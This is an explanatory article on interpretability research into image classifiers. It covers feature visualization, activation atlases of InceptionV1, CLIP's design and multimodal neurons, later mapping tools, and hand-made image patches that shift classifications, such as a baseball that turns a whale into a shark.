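# Activation atlases, the OpenAI Microscope and multimodal neurons in CLIP

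## How researchers look inside an image network

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the AI company OpenAI and their collaborators published three projects on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. All three concern networks that recognize images. An activation atlas is a map of the visual patterns that one layer of such a network responds to. The OpenAI Microscope is a public catalogue of visualizations of individual neurons. Multimodal neurons, which researchers found in a network called CLIP, respond to a single concept whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or a written word.

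Researchers need to look inside image networks because nobody writes down the rules that separate a cat from a car. Engineers choose a structure with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The finished network may classify very well, but a reader cannot tell from the list of weights what any of them is for.

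### What a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A series of layers then transforms the grid. In a convolutional network each layer is a set of detectors, and each detector applies the same weights at every position in the image. It multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer's output by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Such a detector is a neuron, also known as a channel, and its output at a given position is its activation, a measure of how strongly it responds there. The outputs of all the neurons of one layer at one position, taken together, form an activation vector. (Usage varies: some of the papers keep "neuron" for a detector at one position and "channel" for the detector as a whole.)

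Most of the early work examines one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described its design in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and won that year's ImageNet competition with it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The competition supplied about 1.2 million of them for training, and entrants had to assign images to 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The winning entry combined the answers of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses omitted the right class for 6.67% of images. A single network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure. The single-network figure is more relevant here because interpretability researchers study one network at a time.

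InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights, but researchers usually refer to its nine larger modules, from mixed3a to mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. Each module runs detectors with windows of several sizes in parallel branches and stacks their outputs. In 4c, near the middle of the network, the four branches supply 128, 256, 64 and 64 neurons, for a total of 512. The output of 4c covers a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so a single image produces 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each, or about 100,000 activations. Neurons in deeper layers respond to more complex features. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a progression from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

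After the last module, the network averages the activations of each of that module's 1,024 neurons over the remaining 7 by 7 positions. It then computes a score for every class, the logit, as a weighted sum of those averages. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each class, where z is the class's logit, by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. A class can therefore gain probability because its own logit rose or because the logits of other classes fell. Logits distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to prefer them when studying what counts as evidence for a class.

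Researchers connect an activation with a class through attribution, which estimates how much the activation raises or lowers the class's logit. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) multiplied the activation by the rate at which the logit changes with it. In layer 5b this gives the exact contribution, because only an average and a weighted sum lie between the activation and the logit. In earlier layers it is an approximation that treats all the later layers as one linear step. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers well founded, and they trusted attribution to high-level features near the output more than attribution to pixels.

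### Two ways to find out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization makes an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the form of the method that activation atlases later used. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure starts from random noise, measures the neuron's activation, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter that activation, and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. Olah and colleagues repeated this for 2,560 steps per image. The target can also be the logit of a class or a direction in the layer, meaning any fixed combination of neurons.

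On its own, the method fills the image with fine-grained static that strongly excites the neuron but looks nothing like a photograph. The researchers therefore shifted, rescaled and slightly rotated the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes could keep the activation high. They also optimized the image's frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels, which reduced the static further. Other researchers constrain the image more heavily, using a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This makes the pictures far more realistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

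The other tool is simpler. Researchers run a large collection of real images through the network and rank them by how strongly they excite the neuron. The top images are called the neuron's dataset examples. They show the variety of real inputs that excite the neuron, and images further down the list show what excites it only moderately. But features often occur together in real images. If the top photographs all show dogs on lawns, researchers can't tell from these alone whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass. An optimized image is better evidence, since whatever appears in it is there because it raised the activation.

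Optimization usually yields one extreme image, which can mislead. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron in layer 4a, unit 143. The first optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might have concluded that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then optimized several images at once, rewarding them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the neuron. Rewarding difference can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, including eyes.

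Feature visualization and dataset examples work best as checks on each other, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020). Feature visualization establishes that a pattern causes a neuron to respond, while dataset examples test what activates it in practice and may reveal a second kind of trigger. To study neurons that respond to curves, the researchers also drew artificial curves of varying radius and angle, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next began, and examined the weights connecting the neurons to earlier layers. They acknowledged that some rare stimulus of another kind might still activate the same neurons.

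Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and are called polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, known as 4e:55. Optimized images for it show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues listed its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that these share no subtle common feature, since the optimized images show whiskers and eyes in one place and shiny car fronts in another. They suspected that polysemantic neurons arise because a network spreads each feature over many neurons, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons. They called such neurons a major challenge to their programme, because a label such as "cat detector" is wrong for part of what the neuron does.

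Neuron 4e:55 also casts doubt on whether single neurons are the right unit to study. A neuron is only one of infinitely many directions in a layer. *Feature Visualization* reports that randomly chosen directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons did. On this evidence, neurons are a reasonable place to start, but they may not be the natural parts of a network.

### CLIP

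Unlike InceptionV1, which has a fixed list of 1,000 classes, CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, has no fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

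CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one. Their dot product (multiply them entry by entry and add the results) measures how well the picture and text match. Training is contrastive. Each step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the dot product of every image with every text, which gives a table of more than a billion entries with one row per image and one column per text. Only the entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Each row is treated as a classification problem of finding the text that belongs to the image, and each column as one of finding the image that belongs to the text. The training procedure averages the two errors and adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and false pairs lower.

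The researchers trained CLIP to match whole texts with images because this objective needed less compute. Their first attempt, a model that produced the caption word by word, learned to recognize ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, in any order. Switching the simpler model to the matching objective made it four times as efficient.

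A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns each text into a vector. CLIP picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. That matched ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Adding "A photo of a" to the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging across 80 such phrases added another 3.5.

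Zero-shot CLIP was much weaker at counting objects, reading satellite images and finding tumours in tissue. On most datasets it fell 10 to 25 points short of a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activations with labelled examples. So the activations held class information that CLIP did not use when it classified images by text descriptions.

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP with different image encoders. Five use ResNets, which are convolutional, so the description above of neurons and positions applies to them, except that they replace the final averaging with a step that weights some positions more than others. The 2021 study of multimodal neurons examined one of these five, RN50x4, which needs about four times the computation of a ResNet-50. The other three versions use vision transformers. The 76.2% comes from the largest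 of those three, not from RN50x4, the network whose neurons OpenAI catalogued.

Most later research on CLIP uses the vision-transformer versions. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps one vector for each patch position. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to take from each of the others and adds the resulting mixture to that position's vector. An extra position, the class token, corresponds to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. CLIP takes its final image vector from the class token.

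Other groups have since trained the same design on public data, most prominently in the OpenCLIP models, but these are not fully independent replications. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, a widely used training set for OpenCLIP, were filtered with OpenAI's own CLIP models. A quirk found in both families may therefore have passed from OpenAI's models to OpenCLIP through the filtered data.

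### The Clarity team and Distill

This line of work began at Google, where researchers released DeepDream in 2015. The program exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a picture, and it became better known for psychedelic art than as research. *Feature Visualization* followed on November 7, 2017, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* on March 6, 2018, when its lead author, Chris Olah, was still at the Google Brain team. Olah then led interpretability research at OpenAI, where the group was called Clarity. Its members included Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov.

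*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong, Schubert, Olah and colleagues, introduced the atlas on March 6, 2019. It was joint work with researchers at Google. Wikipedia's entry on the journal *Distill* places the first author, Shan Carter, at Google Brain, though Carter was at OpenAI by the time *Zoom In* was published on March 10, 2020. The Microscope also opened in 2020. In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI published its study of CLIP's multimodal neurons and added RN50x4 to the Microscope.

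The articles on feature visualization and atlases appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal that Google, OpenAI and others founded in 2017 for work with interactive graphics. Olah and Carter were publishing in a journal they helped edit. Distill (2018) acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common in such a small field and said it often brought in independent acting editors to resolve them. Phillip Isola filled that role for the atlas article.

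On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus because its volunteer editors were struggling with burnout and had come to doubt that a journal was the right form for such work. Olah, who has left OpenAI, co-founded the AI company Anthropic and still works on reverse engineering neural networks.

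## Activation atlases and how they are made

By 2018 researchers could draw feature visualizations of single neurons and of the activation vectors that a single photograph produces. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* begins with the limits of both methods. A person can look through pictures of all 512 neurons in layer 4c, but the network rarely uses one neuron in isolation. The article compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about what English can express than a list of common words does. Pictures of a photograph's activation vectors show neurons in combination, but they cover only that photograph, and nobody can compare a million such sets by eye.

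OpenAI said that a map of what a layer commonly represents might reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. Engineers can review the paths through critical software's code before deploying it, but they have no comparable way to review a neural network.

An earlier global map, Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, used the 4,096 activations that each of 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs produced in a late layer of a convolutional network. The t-SNE algorithm placed photographs with similar activations close together on a plane. The map shows which photographs the network represents similarly, but, as with dataset examples, viewers have to guess which shared feature is responsible.

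Karpathy's map also distorts distances, because no arrangement on a plane can preserve all the distances between points in 4,096 dimensions. One version of the map marks this distortion with coloured seams that are bright red where the activations of neighbouring photographs are far apart. Activation atlases have the same kind of layout and distortions, but show feature visualizations instead of photographs.

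### From a million images to one map

Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. They kept the activation vector at one random position in each image, avoiding the edges, where the border affects the activations. For layer 4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each.

UMAP, a newer alternative to t-SNE, then assigns each vector a point on a plane. It is designed to keep vectors that are close in the original 512 dimensions close on the plane, so neighbourhoods on the map are more reliable than long distances. The researchers laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then made a feature visualization of each average and placed it in its cell. In some versions, the size of the picture shows how many vectors were averaged.

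The reference code, *Simple Activation Atlas*, implements a smaller version of the procedure. It uses 100,000 vectors from 4c, a number the researchers found was often enough. UMAP compares the vectors by angle and uses the 20 nearest neighbours of each. The grid has 20 cells on each side, and the code leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank. If the points were spread evenly, each of the 400 pictures would summarize 250 vectors, each from a different image.

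Averaging makes the map readable, but it also means that a picture in an atlas may not correspond to anything in a real image. If a cell contains two very different groups of vectors, their average may lie between the groups, where there are no vectors.

### Drawing an average activation

For a single neuron, feature visualization only has to raise one number. For a cell of the atlas, the target is a vector v of 512 averages, and the procedure has to find an image whose activation vector h resembles it. The usual score for a direction in a layer is the dot product h·v. Carter and colleagues changed it to

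(h · v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. This equals the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

An example with two neurons shows why the change matters. Suppose the average in a cell is v = (1, 1), so both neurons are equally active. An image that produces h = (2, 2) has exactly the right mixture, and its dot product with v is 4. An image that produces h = (6, 0) leaves the second neuron inactive, yet its dot product is 6, so maximizing the dot product would select the wrong image. With n = 4, the score for (2, 2) stays at 4 because the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. For (6, 0) the angle is 45 degrees, the cosine is about 0.71 and its fourth power is 0.25, which reduces the score to 1.5. The first neuron alone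 would have to reach 16 to match the score of (2, 2). With n = 1 the penalty would be too weak, and (6, 0) would still score higher, with 4.24 against 4.

Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) explain in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* that the cosine alone would not work either, because it ignores size. An image that barely excites the neurons, with h = (0.02, 0.02), would score as well as one with h = (2, 2). The combined objective gives the weaker image only 0.04. Hamblin and colleagues set n to 4, the same power that the atlas code uses. The code also keeps the cosine term from falling below 0.1. Each picture starts from random noise, whose activations may be almost at right angles to the target, and without this floor the score would be so flat there that the optimization would have little gradient to follow.

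Another adjustment, whitening, corrects for some neurons being much more active than others and for many rising and falling together. The code multiplies the target by the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together. Suppose two unrelated neurons have typical activations of 10 and 1, and their average in a cell is (10, 2). The first is at its usual level and the second is at twice its usual level. Whitening turns the target into (0.1, 2), so the picture emphasizes the second neuron, which is unusually active in this cell. Carter and colleagues reported that whitening can improve the pictures but that they did not fully understand why.

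### Labelling the cells

Each cell also carries the name of the class that it most supports. To find it, the researchers used the attribution method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For an activation vector h and a class c, the attribution is

h · ∇(logit of c)

where ∇ stands for the list of rates at which the logit changes as each neuron's activation rises. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the rates are 0.2 and −0.5, the attribution is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, a slight push towards the class. The researchers computed this for all 1,000 classes and every sampled vector, then averaged the results within each cell. The class with the highest average became the label.

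In early layers the labels mean little. A patch of rippled green texture may be part of a cabbage in one photograph and a curtain in another, so its effect on the "cabbage" logit depends on the rest of the image. Averaging over many images cancels most of these effects and leaves 1,000 numbers close to zero, the largest of which may be largest by chance. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls the top classes in early layers fairly arbitrary. In late layers the vectors represent whole objects, which count for or against a class in almost any context, so the labels are more consistent.

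### The map of layer 4c

The top left of the layer 4c atlas contains animal heads, grouped more by the eyes, fur and noses that many mammals share than by species. Below them are different kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various surfaces. Further down, only the ground remains, with labels such as "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant".

The sandy and rocky ground blends into beaches, and the beaches into lakes and oceans. Many of the water cells are labeled as animals, such as "starfish" or "stingray", although no animal is visible. Water raises the logits of animals that appear in water in ImageNet photographs. Freshwater and sea labels are mixed, with "hippopotamus" and "lakeside" among the "starfish" cells, so the layer does not appear to separate the two at this depth.

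The opposite side of the map has many variants of text, which support classes such as "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". A region of people sits above the text. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in a large share of its photographs, and these cells support classes for things they hold, wear or do, such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The skin colour in the pictures is nearly uniform, which the researchers suspected reflects the training photographs. Round foods and fruit lie between the people and the animals, arranged mostly by colour, with labels such as "lemon", "orange" and "fig".

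The researchers also traced paths across the map. The number of fruits in a picture grows along one path, and a single person becomes a crowd along another. A path through the plants goes from sharp to blurred foliage, a difference that might help the network judge size, because close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. The researchers drew these paths after seeing the flat map, and a path that is smooth there may jump around in the original 512 dimensions. The paths therefore only suggest what the layer encodes, and confirming this would require measurements on the full vectors.

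### From one layer to the next

Atlases of successive layers show the regions forming. Layer 4a has one vague area of mammal-like pictures. In 4b, people and animals have separated, with fruit and other food between them, and by 4c each group has stretched into what the researchers call "peninsulas". Early layers place pictures with similar textures, such as fabrics, together, while later layers have separate areas for particular kinds of clothing.

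The researchers followed the class "cabbage" through layers 3b, 4c and 5b, looking only at the cells that support it. The captions in Google's blog post on activation atlases describe the pictures in 3b as too unspecific to identify, those in 4c as clearly leaves, though of no identifiable plant, and those in 5b as unmistakably cabbage, with leaves curving into round heads. The pictures become more specific partly because a position in a later layer receives information from a larger area of the image, so its activation vector can describe a whole object.

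New concepts also seem to form from combinations of old ones. In layer 4c, sand and water occupy separate cells, and both strongly support "sandbar". In layer 5b, a single picture contains both. This fits the idea that the network builds its concept of a sandbar from sand and water, but the atlas alone does not prove it. A cell that averaged separate sand and water vectors could produce much the same picture. Ruling this out would require looking at the individual vectors in the cell.

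### Fireboats and streetcars

Looking at a single class shows more clearly how an atlas can explain a decision. Carter and colleagues took the full atlas of a layer and made each picture more opaque the more its cell contributes to the logit for "fireboat" (a vessel that pumps water onto fires). Cells that contribute little to the logit, or lower it, become invisible.

In 5b, just before the logits, the remaining pictures correspond closely to the class. In 4d, three modules earlier, the visible cells fall into separate clusters, which the researchers summed up as "Windows + crane + water". Photographs of fireboats contain all three: rows of cabin windows, crane-like equipment on deck, and the water around the boat.

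The cluster of windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs other evidence to tell the two classes apart. When the researchers highlighted "streetcar" in the same atlas, a region of background buildings also became prominent. Buildings favour "streetcar", while water favours "fireboat". The same cells serve both classes, and later layers combine them differently.

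This account of how the network produces its answer is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The attributions are only approximate in a layer as early as 4d, and the researchers acknowledged picking the regions that best illustrate the contrast. They also did not test whether erasing the crane from a photograph would lower the "fireboat" logit. They did run similar experiments on other classes, pasting small images into photographs after studying atlases restricted to one or two classes.

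### What an atlas leaves out, and what later tools recovered

An atlas shows only the activations that the sampled images produce. Carter and colleagues sampled from the training set because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognize. The atlas therefore omits any combination of neurons that the network can represent but that ImageNet photographs never activate.

Hamblin and colleagues optimized images for chosen combinations of two neurons, whether or not those combinations occur in photographs. For each pair they tried 60 mixtures, each from five random starts. In an early layer of InceptionV1, they examined two neurons that respond to stripes in opposite orientations and are rarely active together. Optimization also had great difficulty finding an image that excited both. Other pairs that seldom occur together in photographs were easy to combine. The method can therefore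 separate combinations that are merely rare from those that the network seems to prevent, though failing to find an image is weaker evidence than finding one. It also works with only two neurons at a time, so it cannot replace a map of a layer with 512 neurons.

Even for the images in the sample, an atlas does not show how each activation vector is composed. A viewer sees a picture with sand and water but cannot tell whether the vector is the sum of a sand component and a water component. The flat map also cannot show that one component occurs in many distant cells. Carter and colleagues thought matrix factorization might recover some of this structure, but they did not know how.

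Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, came close to that idea. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions for a layer of 768 neurons, and sums of about eight directions reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations. They then laid out the dictionary with UMAP and published it as an interactive map. Each point on this map is a component that many images can share, whereas a point in the 2019 atlas is an average of whole activation vectors.

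That recovers much of the lost composition, but the dictionary still depends on a sample. To make the results stable across training runs, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations from ImageNet. They also found signs that sums of a few independent directions do not fully describe the layer. Many of the directions were more alike than that description predicts, and the activation vectors within one image formed smooth, connected groups. They proposed that each vector is a sum of several blends, such as a blend of animals plus a blend of colours.

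Other tools show connections that an atlas omits. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) drew the neurons most active for a class as a graph, with lines for their strongest influences on one another across layers. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the graph links neurons for scales and for fish. Unlike an atlas, it uses single neurons as its units. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) applied the atlas method to one feature at a time. Its maps arrange the different ways images excite or inhibit that feature, and colour shows which effect dominates.

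#### Comparing layers and models

Different atlases do not share coordinates. Fur may be at the top left in one layer's atlas and at the bottom right in the next, so the researchers had to match regions by eye to make the comparisons between layers described above. Atlases of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare, and Carter and colleagues considered this one of the main reasons atlases could not yet help researchers improve their models.

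Later work has made the most progress on this limit. In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a shared map for neurons from different networks. They first trained a map of one reference network in which neurons that respond to the same images lie close together. Next they positioned the images so that the average position of those that most excite a neuron matches the neuron's own position. They could then place a neuron from any other network at the average position of its top images. The method also works on networks that are still being trained. Park and colleagues used it to observe that one network quickly lost its ability to detect most concepts when they set the learning rate too high.

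Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, obtained shared coordinates from CLIP or a similar model. For each neuron, they collected the images that activate it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and averaged the crops' vectors from the model's image encoder. In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 examples per neuron were enough for a stable average. Since CLIP places text in the same space, a user can type a word and find the neurons that match it, in any layer of any of the networks. However, if CLIP cannot tell two things apart, neurons that respond to them will look the same. Both methods also average over a neuron's top images, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars is placed somewhere between the two.

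Some methods compare networks without a common map. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, looked for visual concepts that two networks share and concepts that only one represents well. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) describes a method that filters out the structure two networks share and displays what remains. The method recovered differences the researchers already knew about and found unexpected ones. This is close to the comparison that the 2019 article left to future work.

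The idea has also spread to language models. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through a new model and one whose features already had labels. They then found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, so that they could transfer the labels to the new model. Their "atlas" is a labelled dictionary without pictures, but it provides a fixed reference, which the original atlases lacked.

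#### Grids, clusters and settings

The grid is an odd way to group vectors, because it uses their positions in the flat layout and ignores the original space. A clustering algorithm such as k-means works on the original vectors and finds centres close to groups the network really produces. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. They gave no measurements to support this. They also preferred the grid because it can become finer as the user zooms in, while every region stays in place.

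In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) objected that averaging over the flat layout can combine vectors that were far apart before UMAP moved them together. They sorted the activation vectors by length into overlapping bands and clustered each band in the original space. They then linked clusters from neighbouring bands that shared vectors, producing a graph whose branches can show where the activations of two classes separate. This keeps the flat layout's distortion out of the averages, but it requires choosing settings such as the number of bands, their overlap and the distance at which two vectors count as neighbours.

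Settings at every stage affect the original atlases. UMAP and t-SNE can map the same data differently, as can either algorithm with different parameters. Cell size matters as bar width does in a histogram, and cells that are too large can hide a feature in the average.

No later tool has removed this dependence. In the closest recent descendant of the 2019 method, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of human tissue. They used t-SNE instead of UMAP, took their vectors from the class token, and optimized each picture to bring its activations as close as possible to the average vector, whereas the original objective favours matching the vector's angle. After inspecting all 24 layers on one dataset, they chose layer 14 because earlier layers showed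 mostly simple structure and later ones became fragmented. They noted that the results are sensitive to the layer, the optimization and the layout algorithm, among other things.

Gustav and colleagues added a test that the original work lacked. Four pathologists independently named the tissue in each picture, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 for real images and 0.58 for atlas pictures. For atlas pictures of cancers, it was 0.82 with a few broad groups but only 0.11 with eleven narrower types. The pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were narrower, so the researchers attributed the drop to similarity between the cancers rather than faults in the atlas pictures.

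In the simpler tasks, the attribution labels matched the pathologists' answers about as closely as the pathologists matched one another. This agreement shows that experts recognize the same things in the pictures, but not that the network relies on those things when it classifies an image, and Gustav and colleagues did not claim that it does. They left tests with other starting images and optimization settings to future work.

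## Using an atlas to predict a network's mistakes

If an atlas shows what a network relies on, someone who studies the atlas should be able to predict how editing a photograph will change the network's answer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues made such predictions and tested them by pasting small pictures into photographs. To choose the pictures, they first needed a map of the evidence for a single class.

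For the fireboat, the researchers faded out the irrelevant cells of a full atlas. A class activation atlas instead leaves out the irrelevant activation vectors and arranges only the remaining ones. The researchers generally got better layouts for these atlases from t-SNE than from UMAP, perhaps because the remaining data are much sparser. In Google's blog post on activation atlases, the atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also woods and snow. The one for "artichoke" includes the texture of the vegetable and purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

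The map's contents depend on the rule for keeping vectors. The rank filter keeps a vector only if its attribution to the chosen class is higher than to any other class. With this filter, the atlas for "snorkel" clearly shows the ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. The magnitude filter keeps a vector if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if its attribution to another class is larger. Fish often appear near snorkelers, so a fish-like vector might have an attribution of 0.6 to "snorkel" and 0.9 to some kind of fish. It would pass the magnitude filter but fail the rank filter. A patch of blue background with an attribution of 0.05 to "snorkel" and less to every other class would pass only the rank filter.

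The magnitude filter is more useful for finding mistakes because it keeps evidence that seems to belong to a different class. Carter and colleagues used it to compare pairs of similar classes. They set each picture's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, so evidence for one class is on the left, evidence for the other is on the right, and evidence that supports both equally is in the middle. They used t-SNE to set the vertical positions, placing similar pictures near each other.

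### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side had clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side had shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The researchers guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks. If so, adding a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeler should make the network more likely to classify it as "scuba diver". They pasted a picture of a locomotive into an ImageNet photograph labelled "snorkel", and the top class changed to "scuba diver". With a larger locomotive, the top class became "steam locomotive".

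In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side showed water, triangular fins and, unexpectedly, something that looked like a baseball. Its attributions pointed to several kinds of ball, most strongly to "baseball". The same detector seemed to respond to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark", and a bigger baseball changed it to "baseball". The fin and the water already support "great white shark" to some extent, which may be why the small baseball was enough to change the top class. The bigger one adds so much evidence for "baseball" that it outweighs the rest of the photograph.

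Most of the differences between "frying pan" and "wok" were sensible. OpenAI described the frying pans on the map as squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. But the wok side also had noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for "frying pan", but by less than the other patches had lowered the scores for their original classes. Carter and colleagues pointed out that the noodle pictures were closer to the middle of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller. This suggests that the plot can indicate the size of an effect as well as its direction, although they gave this explanation after seeing the result and did not predict it.

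The noodles and the baseball reveal different kinds of mistake. Baseballs and sharks rarely appear together, but the network confuses them because one detector responds to two things that look alike. Carter and colleagues called such a detector a "multi-use" feature. (The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 is a harder case, because its triggers do not look alike.) In the noodle example, the network may recognize the noodles correctly and still mislabel the pan. The researchers suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Noodles would then be a helpful clue on similar photographs, but would mislead the network on photographs from a kitchen where people cook noodles in frying pans.

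OpenAI considered the noodles particularly interesting because they are correlated with the right answer without causing it. Olah told VentureBeat in 2019 that this resembles social bias, where a model can learn something that happens to go with an answer in its training set. Adding photographs of noodles in frying pans to the training set should weaken the correlation, but the baseball problem doesn't come from a misleading association that engineers could balance out. An atlas can't establish which kind of mistake a cell reveals, so someone would have to count how often noodles appear in the training photographs to confirm the correlation.

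### How often the patches worked

One altered photograph is weak evidence, so the researchers assembled ten patches for each comparison, including the one described above, and pasted them into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class in question. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about two in five images, or about one in two when the researchers used the most effective size and the best of the four corners. OpenAI reported a rate of 45% for noodles and said that attacks on overloaded detectors were often more effective, with some reaching 93%.

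A patch might also change the network's answer just by covering part of the whale. To control for this, the researchers compared each patch with one made of random noise, which covers the image without showing an object. Noise is a weaker control for the possibility that almost any distinct object could change the answer when two classes are already easy to confuse. Ordinary objects that the map does not connect with sharks would be a better control for that.

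These patches are weak attacks. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues had already shown a much stronger method, using optimization to design a sticker that pushes a classifier towards a chosen class in almost any scene. With the sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker can print such a sticker without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial patches work far more reliably than their own, but argued that theirs were interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the network.

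The evidence for that understanding has a selection problem. Carter and colleagues noted that many things on a map do not lead to a working patch. Some comparisons reveal none, and some promising pictures have little or no effect. The rate of two in five therefore describes how often chosen patches worked on new photographs, not how often an atlas's predictions are right. Measuring the latter would require writing down every prediction before testing any. Carter and colleagues also tested only InceptionV1.

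Even so, a successful prediction is better evidence than a picture alone. In *Shark or Baseball?*, a WIRED article carried by MacSurfer, Olah described the usual concern about interpretability research, "that maybe you're fooling yourself". Feature visualizations are blurry, and a viewer who sees a baseball in one may be reading it into the picture. The network's classification of an altered photograph doesn't depend on what the viewer sees. The prediction was also specific. Most people would expect a baseball to make the label "baseball" more likely, but few would guess that it makes the network label a whale a shark. If the baseball had failed to do so, as it easily could have, the researchers would have had reason to doubt their reading of the map.

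The experiment shows that a baseball shifts the answer towards "great white shark", but not that the detector on the map is responsible. Showing that would have required suppressing the detector and checking whether the baseball lost its effect. Attributions had also already linked the cell to "baseball", so a plain list of attributions might have led to the same guess without the pictures.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

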